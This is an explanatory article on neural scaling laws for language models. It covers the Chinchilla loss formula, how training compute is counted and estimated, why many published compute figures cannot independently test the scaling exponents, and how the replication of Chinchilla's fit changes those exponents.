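# Checking neural scaling-law exponents against independently reported training compute

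## Scaling laws, their exponents and training compute

Neural scaling laws are formulas that relate a language model's prediction error to the size of the model, the amount of text it learns from and the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers obtain them by training a series of models, measuring the error of each and fitting a curve to the results. The curves are close to power laws. Each time the training computation grows tenfold, the part of the error that training can remove shrinks by roughly the same proportion, and the exponent determines that proportion.

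*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) described scaling laws for the transformer, the neural-network design behind most large language models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and fitted the formula that most later work uses. A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it relies on a fitted curve to decide beforehand how large that model should be. Forecasters use the same curves to estimate how much computation a given improvement will take.

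### Loss and the standard formula

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, measured on text it did not see in training. Raschka (2026) works through an example with a four-word sentence in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A correct token given a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39, and one given a probability of one has a loss of zero, so lower is better.

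The standard formula gives the loss L of a trained model in terms of N and D. N is the number of parameters, the values inside the network that training sets. D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, including repeats.

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The other five symbols are constants that researchers fit to their training runs. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, since even an ideal predictor cannot know which of several plausible words a writer will pick. The size term, A/N^α, is the penalty for having only N parameters, however well they are trained. The data term, B/D^β, is the penalty for training on only D tokens, which limits both the number of training steps and the size of the sample. These two terms make up the reducible loss. The exponents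 α and β determine how fast the size and data terms fall as N and D grow. With α = 0.35, doubling the number of parameters cuts the size term by a little over a fifth.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With their published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the size term is about 0.08 and the data term about 0.16, for a loss of 1.94. Nearly nine tenths of that loss is the irreducible term E, and scaling laws describe how the rest changes with model size and data.

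In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) describe this additive form as arguably the most popular one for fitting, but it is an approximation. Adding the two terms implies that extra data helps a large model exactly as much as a small one. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this on a grid of 404 training runs and found that raising N and D together lowered the loss more than the separate effects would suggest everywhere on the grid. The additive form did well in the middle of the grid and worse at the corners, where a model is very large or very small for its data. Videau and colleagues instead raise the sum of the two terms to a fitted power k. On a second set of runs, this change cut the average prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7% when extrapolating to about ten times the compute of the largest run in the grid.

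### Counting compute

Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Chip speed is measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s. The two are easy to confuse because many papers write "FLOPs" for a total and "FLOPS" for a speed. Kaplan and colleagues used the petaflop/s-day, which is the number of operations a machine completes in one day at 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

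For a dense transformer, one in which every token passes through all the parameters, there is a simple rule:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 comes from matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes about 2N operations per token. As JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* sets out, the backward pass requires two further products of the same size for each matrix. One gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters, which training uses to update them, and the other gives the derivative with respect to the layer's inputs, which is used to compute the derivatives for the layer before. These add 4N operations, for a total of 6N per token and 6ND for the run. For Chinchilla the rule gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

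The 6ND rule leaves out the computation transformers use to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of text they consider at once. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula for the forward pass, the fraction this adds is the context length divided by twelve times the network's width, or about 5% for a width of 1,600 and a context of 1,024 tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues counted every operation for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times the 6ND figure.

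Other designs need a different N or a different constant. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, so N counts only the active parameters. Reflection AI's Beam, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), has 501 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion per token. With 23.8 trillion training tokens, 6ND gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A network that reuses each parameter several times per token needs more than 6ND operations. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports a constant of about 61 for a transformer designed for geometric problems.

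No chip sustains its advertised top speed through a training run. Chips wait for data from memory, for results from other chips and for restarts after failures. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the run achieves:

utilization = (tokens per second × operations per token) / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Engineers call this ratio model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. Its numerator is a calculated operation count, usually 6N times the measured throughput, rather than a hardware reading. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) makes the same distinction between MFU and activity counters on the chip. Operations that a program repeats to save memory therefore do not raise MFU, although the chip performs them.

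Estimating training time from total compute requires knowing the chips' utilization, the fraction of their peak speed that they achieve. For example, 1,000 chips that each have a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and run at 40% utilization deliver 4 × 10^17 useful operations per second. They would need 17 days to perform the 5.9 × 10^23 operations used to train Chinchilla. Utilization varies widely in practice, and Reflection AI reports 21% for Beam, on 6,144 chips. In much smaller experiments unrelated to language, Brehmer and colleagues found that two models with the same operation count could differ tenfold in training time.

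### From two exponents to one

A developer with a fixed budget C has to choose between a larger model and more data. The formula and the 6ND rule together determine the best choice; Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, give the derivation in full. Since C = 6ND, the budget allows D = C/(6N) tokens. Substituting this leaves N as the only unknown:

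L = E + A N^(−α) + B (6/C)^β N^β

Raising N shrinks the size term and enlarges the data term, because a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. The minimum lies where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA N^(−α−1) + βB (6/C)^β N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back gives a compact condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, then, the size term and the data term stand in a fixed ratio, β to α, whatever the budget. Solving for N and D gives

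N = G (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The exponent on N is the allocation exponent, a = β/(α+β). It determines how fast model size should grow with the budget. If α and β are equal, a is one half, so model size and data grow at the same rate and the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. Hoffmann and colleagues found close to equal growth, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

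Putting the best N and D back into the two terms shows what happens to the loss:

A/N^α = A G^(−α) (C/6)^(−αβ/(α+β))

B/D^β = B G^β (C/6)^(−αβ/(α+β))

Both carry the same power of C. Along the optimal path the formula therefore collapses to

L = E + K C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

where K gathers the constants. This is an exact power law in compute, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also notes. The compute exponent γ is the number that matters most to forecasts. The 6 ends up inside K and has no influence on γ or a. The coupled formula of Videau and colleagues leads to the same expression for the best split, because whatever minimises a sum also minimises a positive power of it, but its compute exponent is k times αβ/(α+β).

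### What a small change in an exponent does

If α = β = 0.35, then γ = 0.175 and reducible loss falls as C^(−0.175). Halving it requires 2^(1/0.175), or about 52 times the compute. Because 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β, this means training a model 7.2 times as large on 7.2 times as much data. Starting from Chinchilla's total loss of 1.94, halving the reducible part would lower the total only to about 1.81.

Now let the two exponents be slightly lower or higher.

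| α = β | γ | Reducible loss left after 10 times the compute | Compute to halve reducible loss | Compute to quarter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.150 | 71% | 102 times | about 10,300 times |
| 0.35 | 0.175 | 67% | 52 times | about 2,760 times |
| 0.40 | 0.200 | 63% | 32 times | 1,024 times |

After a tenfold increase in compute, the three cases differ by a few percentage points of reducible loss, which an experimenter could easily miss. The difference matters more to a forecaster estimating the compute needed to reach a target loss. The highest and lowest exponents in the table give estimates that differ by a factor of three for halving the reducible loss and a factor of ten for quartering it. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published series of training runs and collected formulas that fitted each series at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. When they extrapolated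 to 300 times the largest budget in the series, the formulas' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

Exponents from different formulas cannot be compared directly. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a law with no irreducible term, so their compute exponent, about 0.05, applies to the whole loss. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* notes that halving the loss from 6 to 3 on their graph took a million times the compute, which matches the exponent, since 2^(1/0.05) is about a million. The figure of 52 applies only to the reducible part of the loss.

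The exponent γ also applies only to runs that split their compute near-optimally between model size and data. With α = β = 0.35, a model of twice the optimal size, trained on half the optimal amount of data, has about 3% more reducible loss, which is equivalent to losing 15% of its compute. A model a tenth of the optimal size, trained on ten times the data, has 34% more, equivalent to losing about four fifths. Developers often accept some of this loss because a smaller model costs less to run after training. Beam was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, compared with the compute-optimal figure of 20, although that figure comes from dense models and may not apply to Beam. A check on a run far from the optimal split has to use N and D separately.

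### Experiments and real runs

All these exponents come from controlled experiments in which researchers hold the recipe fixed (architecture, optimizer, settings and data mixture) and vary only model size and the amount of data, mostly at modest scale. The largest budget in the fixed-compute series of Hoffmann and colleagues was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train Beam. Developers do test their own curves at full scale. Reflection AI fitted a compute power law with an irreducible term to a ladder of smaller models and reports that the finished model matched the predicted performance, but the recipe, the loss and the compute figure all came from the company itself.

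Outsiders usually have less data. When OpenAI plotted the loss of its base models from GPT-3.5 onward against date, Raschka wrote that he would still like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Developers publish some compute figures, and for some models there are records of how many chips ran for how long. Can we use this information about real training runs to confirm or refute the exponents estimated from small experiments?

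## What makes a compute figure independent evidence

A published compute figure can help test a scaling exponent only if it could have been inconsistent with the model size, token count and performance used in the test. Many published figures don't meet this condition because someone calculated them from those same numbers.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how the research organisation fills in the compute column of its database of AI models, which many studies of training compute use. The database lists 3,731 models. Epoch AI has the training compute for 1,429 of them, the number of chips for 860, the training time for 558 and the utilization for only 63.

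### Five kinds of compute figure

Some developers publish only a total, so an outsider must assume that they counted in the usual way. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Training Compute Thresholds*, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, because the EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They note that developers rarely report compute and often do not explain their method when they do. A bare total may therefore be an operation count or a hardware count. It may also be off by a factor of two, because some people count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while Epoch AI and chip makers count it as two.

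An operation count is calculated from the architecture and the amount of data, usually with the 6ND rule. It uses the developer's published N and D, and assumes that they are correct and that each parameter is used once per token. The estimate is wrong if the network reuses parameters, or if training passes over the dataset several times and the analyst counts the tokens only once. Epoch AI prefers operation counts when it has enough information, because hardware counts usually require a guess about utilization. This preference is sensible for accuracy, but it means that the best-documented models tend to have compute figures derived from N and D.

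A hardware count multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilization. Developers sometimes report the chips and the hours. The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet and depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Utilization is the weakest input. Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% typical of large runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% for language models. An older guide, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, recommends assuming 30% for large language models, but it lists estimates from 10%, for teams that make little effort to optimize, to 62%, for an especially efficient large system. Profilers, programs that count a network's operations automatically, do not remove this uncertainty because, according to the guide, they can be very inaccurate and omit some operations altogether.

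When a developer publishes almost nothing, analysts can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI collects the scores of models with known compute and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then finds the point on each curve that matches the new model's score and reads off the compute. The scores are observed, but the estimate assumes that the new model gained as much performance from each unit of compute as the models used to fit the curve. A developer with better data or a better architecture would reach the same score with less compute, so the method would overestimate its compute. Epoch AI estimated the compute of 11 models this way, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a comparison of Chinese models with others. It left the figures out of its main database because they were more speculative than most.

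Training compute can also be estimated from cost or power. Dividing the cost of a training run by the price of a chip-hour gives chip-hours, and multiplying those by the chip's peak speed and utilization gives FLOP. The price is uncertain, however. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs at cloud rental prices were about twice those based on hardware depreciation plus energy, so the same cost could imply chip-hours that differ by about a factor of two. The paper's own cost estimates are calculated from chip-hours, so converting them back into compute gives no independent evidence.

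Epoch AI also derives power figures from chip counts. In its separate dataset on GPU clusters, it calculates a site's peak demand by multiplying the number of chips by their rated power, by 1.82 for the rest of the server equipment, and by a factor for cooling and other overheads. When it knows a site's power capacity but not its chips, it sometimes estimates the computing speed from the power and the most likely chip type. This estimate doesn't show which models the site trained or for how long. Metered energy from the training period would be more useful, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use it to infer chip-hours.

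### The circularity argument

The case against most published figures as evidence about exponents can be set out in five steps.

1. A compute figure can test a claim about a model only if it could have contradicted that claim.
2. An operation count is 6 times N times D, so it agrees with the published N and D whether or not they are true.
3. A figure inferred from benchmark scores comes from a curve that links compute to performance, so it agrees with that curve whether or not the new model follows it. Epoch AI tells users to exclude such figures from studies of how benchmarks relate to compute, and its database has a field for filtering them out.
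4. A developer's total with no stated method may be an operation count, so it cannot count as a separate measurement.
5. Chip-hours, electricity readings and cloud bills do not depend on N, D or performance, so they could contradict the published values.

It follows that only records of chip-hours, power or billing add information.

Plotting loss against 6ND is still valid if N and D are correct, because 6ND is then a good measure of compute and the loss is a separate observation that could fall on or off a predicted curve. Hoffmann and colleagues needed no hardware records to fit their exponents, because they had trained the models themselves and knew N and D. Hardware records matter when outsiders have to take those two numbers on trust, though outsiders can use them to check only the product of N and D. Under the 6ND rule, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens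 needs as many operations as one with 140 billion parameters trained on 0.7 trillion tokens. If the developer has released the model's weights, anyone can count N and use the hardware record to check D.

Hardware counts can be circular too, because the usual utilization figure, MFU, is itself calculated from 6N. Substituting it into the hardware formula gives

chips × seconds × peak speed × (tokens per second × 6N) / (chips × peak speed) = 6N × tokens = 6ND

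When a developer reports the number of chips, training hours and MFU, multiplying these by each chip's peak speed only recovers 6ND, because MFU is itself calculated from 6ND. Agreement between the two figures is a useful check on the developer's arithmetic, but it does not confirm N or D.

The utilization in Epoch AI's entry for Meta's Llama 2-70B appears to be derived from the compute estimate rather than measured, so using it to check that estimate would be circular. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta reported 1,720,320 NVIDIA A100 chip-hours, which give 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP at an assumed utilization of 40%. The entry also lists a more precise utilization of 0.4192, which is exactly the result of dividing 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about midway between these two totals, by the peak capacity of those chip-hours.

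Even without a utilization figure, chip-hours set an upper limit on training compute. Meta's chips would have performed 1.93 × 10^24 operations if they had run at full speed throughout. The published N and D imply a utilization of 43%, which is ordinary. Training on 4 trillion tokens would have required 87%, far above the usual range, while 1 trillion would have required only 22%, about what Reflection AI reports for Beam. The chip-hours therefore make a run twice as large very unlikely, but they are compatible with one half the size.

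It also matters who supplies the record, because chip-hours in a developer's own paper come from the same people as N and D. Cloud companies collect their own data for billing and performance monitoring, and Erben and colleagues propose that regulators compare it with developers' reports. They add that multiplying chips by time gives only an upper bound on the size of a training run, since a customer may use the same machines for other work. The comparison is less valuable when the cloud company and the developer are closely tied or the same company.

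### A worked example: ImageGPT

Epoch AI illustrates the hardware method with iGPT-L, a model that OpenAI trained to predict the pixels of an image one after another, as a language model predicts words. OpenAI's *Image GPT* puts the training at roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of one NVIDIA V100 chip running for 2,500 days. It gives neither the number format nor the utilization. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, because a large company was doing the training in 2020, and a utilization of 30%. At 16 bits the chip's peak speed is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so

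2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.30 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

One of the four inputs comes from OpenAI, one is the length of a day, and the other two depend on assumptions.

We can also count the operations used to train this model. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues report 1.362 billion parameters and a million training steps with 128 images each. OpenAI trained iGPT-L at two resolutions. At 32 by 32 pixels, each image is 1,024 tokens and 6ND gives 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 48 by 48, each image is 2,304 tokens and 6ND gives 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. 6ND leaves out the comparisons between tokens, but including them would add only about 6% at the lower resolution and 13% at the higher. Epoch AI's hardware count is therefore 3.4 to 7.6 times the operation count. If the operation counts are right, the chips ran at only 4% to 9% of the peak speed that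 Epoch AI assumed.

Several things could explain the gap. The assumed number format may be wrong. For MedBERT, another model trained on a V100, Epoch AI estimates that not knowing the format or whether training used the chip's specialized matrix units could change the result by a factor of four. Chen and colleagues also tried several learning rates in turn, so the 2,500 days may include more than one run. Their paper mentions 2,048 cores of TPUs, Google's AI chips, so the V100-days may be a conversion from other hardware. Although the developer reported the chip-time figure, an outsider cannot tell which explanation is right.

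Epoch AI expresses this kind of uncertainty with three labels, each of which stands for a 90% confidence interval.

| Label | 90% interval | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 either way | Everything reported, or only the utilization missing |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | Further ambiguity, as with MedBERT's number format |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | Key inputs such as training time and hardware are themselves estimates |

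GPT-4 is in the Speculative group because Epoch AI had to rely on secondhand reports of its hardware and training time. The label reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than the label suggests. The gap for iGPT-L is too large for the Confident interval but fits within the Likely one.

### What counts as training compute

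Two careful analysts with full access to a developer's records could still reach different compute totals, because they may be counting different things.

Hardware counts depend on the number format. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, so an analyst who assumes the 16-bit format BF16 for a run that used the 8-bit format FP8 will get about half the true total at a given utilization. When a run mixes formats, the hardware count needs the right peak speed for each phase. An operation count stays the same, since one multiplication is one operation in any format. Epoch AI does not adjust for the possibility that operations are worth more at higher precision. Erben and colleagues also count all formats equally, arguing that models trained with the same number of operations at 32 and 16 bits perform almost equally well. Developers have moved to shorter formats as their training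 runs have grown, so outdated assumptions about format could produce an error that increases with scale. Such an error would change the slope of a fitted curve, unlike an equal percentage error in every figure.

Another difference comes from recomputed activations. To save memory, many training programs discard some activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work per token by a third, from 6N to 8N operations, without adding data or parameters. Epoch AI's database therefore records hardware FLOPs utilization, which reflects the throughput measured on the chips, separately from MFU, but has it for only 25 models. Hardware utilization avoids the circularity of MFU, but an analyst has to subtract the repeated operations before comparing a compute figure based on it with 6ND.

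For mixture-of-experts models, an operation count calculated from parameters can depend heavily on whether it uses active or total parameters. For Beam, using total parameters would inflate the count 21-fold. A hardware count doesn't involve this choice, because the chips perform only the operations of the active blocks.

Failed runs and experiments mainly distort compute figures derived from costs or from a company's total chip use. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final training run, once experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning are included. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out abandoned branches because these contribute nothing to the final parameters. This is also the right choice for testing scaling laws, because D counts only the tokens that trained the finished model. A cloud bill for the whole project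 would therefore be usable only if the final run could be separated from everything else.

The standard scaling formula describes the loss from pre-training, the long initial phase of next-token prediction, so a test of the formula needs the compute of that phase alone. Epoch AI's totals also include post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or improves its reasoning. This made little difference when pre-training took 90% to 99% of the compute, as it did when the EU drafted its AI Act. It matters more for recent reasoning models. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as the pre-training of its base model.

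Epoch AI's totals also leave out the compute that other models use to produce training data. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating synthetic text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs, raises the same problem. The smaller model can perform better than expected from its own training compute because it benefits from the compute used to train the larger one. A loss that looks too low for the reported C might then result from the training method and be weak evidence about the exponent.

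### How well the counts agree

Erben and colleagues compared hardware and operation counts for 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. The two counts differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. This is much closer agreement than the iGPT-L example would suggest, and it is close enough for the paper's purpose of deciding whether a model exceeds a legal threshold. The paper recommends that developers report both figures and that regulators use an average. The main text recommends the geometric mean and an annex recommends the harmonic mean, which are almost the same when the counts differ by a factor of 1.4. Erben and colleagues would treat a disagreement of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer had broken the reporting rules.

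Checking N and D is a more demanding use, because the operation count and the hardware count have to stay separate. Averaging them would put the operation count into the figure that is supposed to test it. The factor of 1.4 may also overstate how well the methods agree, since any hardware count that uses a reported MFU will match 6ND almost automatically.

Epoch AI ran a broader consistency test on trends, using 63 models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest by training compute at release, excluding models fine-tuned from others. It estimated how fast chip speed, the number of chips and training time had grown, then compared the product of those growth rates with the growth rate of the compute figures in its database.

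| Quantity | Median growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 |
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 |
| Training time | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 |
| Product of the three, for models with all of them | 4.27 times | 3.58 to 4.93 |
| Recorded training compute | 4.17 times | 3.74 to 4.62 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives only 3.6, because each quantity is missing for different models. For models with all three, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year, close to the 4.17 for recorded compute. The 90% interval for the difference between the two trends ran from −0.4 to 0.7, so Epoch AI found no significant discrepancy.

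This is reassuring about the database as a whole, but the test is only partly independent. Where Epoch AI had derived a model's compute from its hardware, the same chips, hours and peak speed appear on both sides of the comparison. Epoch AI also assumed the most likely number format where the format was unknown. The interval is also wide for this purpose. If it is in the same units as the growth rates, a difference of 0.7 a year would compound to a factor of about two over five years.

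The product does not include utilization. Epoch AI had utilization figures for only 22 of the models, and among these utilization rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.2. Epoch AI omitted this trend because the data were poor and the effect was small compared with the others. At 1.1 a year, though, utilization would rise by 60% in five years, and hardware counts that assumed a constant 30% would increasingly underestimate the true totals.

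### From compute to exponents

Even without these problems, an exact count of a training run's operations from a cloud company's logs would confirm only C and, with it, the product of N and D. The count would give no information about α, β or γ, because two models with the same N and D use the same compute under the 6ND rule, even if loss falls quickly with scale in one model's family and slowly in the other's.

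The exponents affect only the loss, so a compute figure can test them only when paired with a loss. The compute law L = E + K C^(−γ) has three unknown constants, so solving for them takes at least three such pairs, from models of different sizes. The models must share one training recipe and a near-optimal split between parameters and data, and their losses must be measured on the same text. Even if three pairs were exact, testing whether the curve itself is right would require a fourth.

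## How tightly training experiments fix the exponents

An outside check on the exponents is useful only if it can reduce the uncertainty that training experiments leave. The Chinchilla experiments are the best place to measure that uncertainty, because other researchers have recovered the results of 245 of the runs and refitted the formula.

### Three ways to fit the Chinchilla runs

Hoffmann and colleagues analysed their runs in three ways. In the first, they trained models ranging from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, training each size four times on amounts of data that spanned a factor of 16. They then found the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute and fitted a power law to the sizes of these models.

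For the second, Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to the losses plotted against model size and took its lowest point as the best size. They then fitted a power law through the nine results.

These two methods gave allocation exponents of 0.50 and 0.49. These values do not determine α, β or γ, because any pair of equal exponents, whether both are 0.30 or both are 0.40, produces an allocation exponent of 0.5.

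The third method fits the whole formula to the final losses of all the runs, so it is the only one that yields a compute exponent. It looks for the five constants that minimize the total mismatch between predicted and measured losses on a logarithmic scale. Hoffmann and colleagues measured this mismatch with the Huber function, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few odd runs cannot dominate. A standard search algorithm, L-BFGS, starts from a guess at the constants and adjusts them to reduce the mismatch until further improvement is negligible. Different starting guesses can lead to different results, so they tried a grid of 4,500 and kept the best fit, which gave α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and E = 1.69.

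The third method's result did not agree with the other two. It implied an allocation exponent of 0.46, with an 80% interval from 0.454 to 0.455. The second method's interval, 0.462 to 0.534, was 72 times as wide and did not overlap with it. For the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, the third method recommended 40 billion parameters and the first recommended 67 billion.

### The replication

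Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the third method using data they recovered from one of the original paper's figures. Each dot in the figure is a model. Its horizontal position shows the training compute, its vertical position shows the model size, and its colour shows the loss. The figure is a vector graphic, so the file contains the coordinates and colour of every dot. The colour scale has only 256 shades, which limits the precision of the recovered losses to about 0.01. Besiroglu and colleagues set aside five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which had unusually high losses, and fitted the other 240:

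L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The size exponent barely changed, but the data exponent rose from 0.28 to 0.37 and the irreducible loss, E, rose from 1.69 to 1.82. Bootstrapping, which here meant repeating the fit on 4,000 random resamples of the runs, gave standard errors of about 0.02 for each exponent and 0.03 for E.

Two mistakes in the original analysis explain the difference. One was rounding β to 0.28 from the 0.2849 given in the Chinchilla paper's source file. This inflates the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. Restoring the missing digits removes most of the visible mismatch with the data.

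The other mistake, which one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed, was averaging the misfit over the runs instead of adding it up when searching for the best constants. With several hundred runs, averaging made each improvement several hundred times smaller, so the improvements fell below the algorithm's stopping threshold too early. The same thing happened during bootstrapping. The constants barely changed from where they started, so every resample gave nearly the same values and the confidence interval came out far too narrow.

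Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would require about 600,000 runs. Hoffmann and colleagues had probably used fewer than 500. The published interval for the allocation exponent was 0.001 wide, while Besiroglu and colleagues' own 80% interval was about 0.05 wide. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so narrowing the interval 50-fold would take 2,500 times as many runs.

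The new constants resolve the disagreement between the three methods. They give an allocation exponent of 0.51 and an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla. The published constants implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter.

Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling*, a blog post with the same main title as the replication, later reported a second extraction from the figure, with model sizes that differed from the replication's by about 10%. Fitting the revised sizes gave α = 0.33, β = 0.37 and E = 1.80, all within about one standard error of the replication's estimates. The revision assumed that a dashed line in the figure marked 40 billion parameters. After hearing from Besiroglu, the blogger concluded that the line was at 39.554 billion, which is enough to explain the discrepancy. The axis positions in the replication's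 code imply exactly that number, so the first extraction was probably right. Even if it was wrong, the revision lowers γ by only about 0.004.

### The range of compute exponents

Halving the reducible loss takes 91 times the compute with the published exponents (γ = 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62 = 0.154) and 49 times with the replication's (γ = 0.178). The difference matters because many people had used the published constants. Besiroglu and colleagues list several examples, including Epoch AI's own upper bound on the compute needed to train models that could replace human researchers.

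The replication's estimate is also sensitive to a few runs. When Besiroglu and colleagues restored the five unusual runs, β rose to 0.45 and E to 1.89. This gives a γ of 0.196, and the factor by which compute must grow to halve the reducible loss falls to 35.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) tests the same data differently, replacing the five-constant formula with a small neural network that learns loss as a function of N and D without assuming a power law. The network roughly halved the average squared error on held-out runs, and its compute-optimal curve had an exponent of 0.16. The standard formula assumes a single β for all model sizes, but fitting each size separately gave data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6.

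*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) used other runs by Hoffmann and colleagues, on the web-text dataset C4. The best model size and the best amount of data grew at the same rate on that dataset, so the paper constrained α and β to be equal in its fit, which gave 0.353 for both.

| Fit | α | β | E | γ | Compute to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.69 | 0.154 | 91 times |
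| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | 0.348 | 0.366 | 1.82 | 0.178 | 49 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, all 245 runs | 0.345 | 0.452 | 1.89 | 0.196 | 35 times |
| *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, neural network | – | – | – | 0.16 | 76 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, C4 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 1.87 | 0.176 | 51 times |

The published fit resulted from a known error, so its γ deserves little weight. The other estimates still range from 0.16 to 0.196. Three of them draw on the same set of recovered runs and differ only in which runs were included and what curve was assumed.

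### How the irreducible loss trades off against the exponents

The first three rows of the table are fits of the standard formula to the same series of experiments, and in them a higher E goes with a higher γ. This follows from the shape of the curve. Let s be the slope, the amount by which the loss falls for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Differentiating L = E + K C^(−γ) gives

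s = γ(L − E)

Experiments measure L and s fairly directly, but they cannot measure E because no one can train a model with unlimited parameters and data. If a fit puts E higher, less of the measured loss is reducible, so the reducible part must fall faster, with a higher γ, to produce the same slope.

The two Chinchilla fits illustrate this. At about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, the middle of the range of budgets in the fixed-compute series, both fits give a loss of 2.52, and their slopes are nearly equal, at 0.127 for the published constants with their full digits and 0.125 for the replication's. The reducible part of that loss is larger in the published fit (0.82, compared with 0.70 in the replication) but shrinks more slowly. The table below shows both fits along their own optimal paths.

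| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss with the published constants | Loss with the replication's constants |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^18 (smallest budget in the series) | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| 1.3 × 10^20 | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| 3 × 10^21 (largest budget in the series) | 2.20 | 2.22 |
| 10^24 | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| 10^26 | 1.79 | 1.88 |

The curves differ by less than 1% over the range of the experiments but diverge beyond it. Forecasts there depend on E, the irreducible loss, as well as γ. The published fit has the lower γ, which by itself would imply slower improvement with compute, but it predicts lower losses for large models because its E is also lower. It puts the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.90 at 10^24 FLOP, while the replication puts it at 2.1 × 10^25, or 21 times as much. Reaching 1.80 would take about 7 × 10^25 FLOP according to the published fit, but no amount of compute would be enough according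 to the replication, because its irreducible loss is above 1.80.

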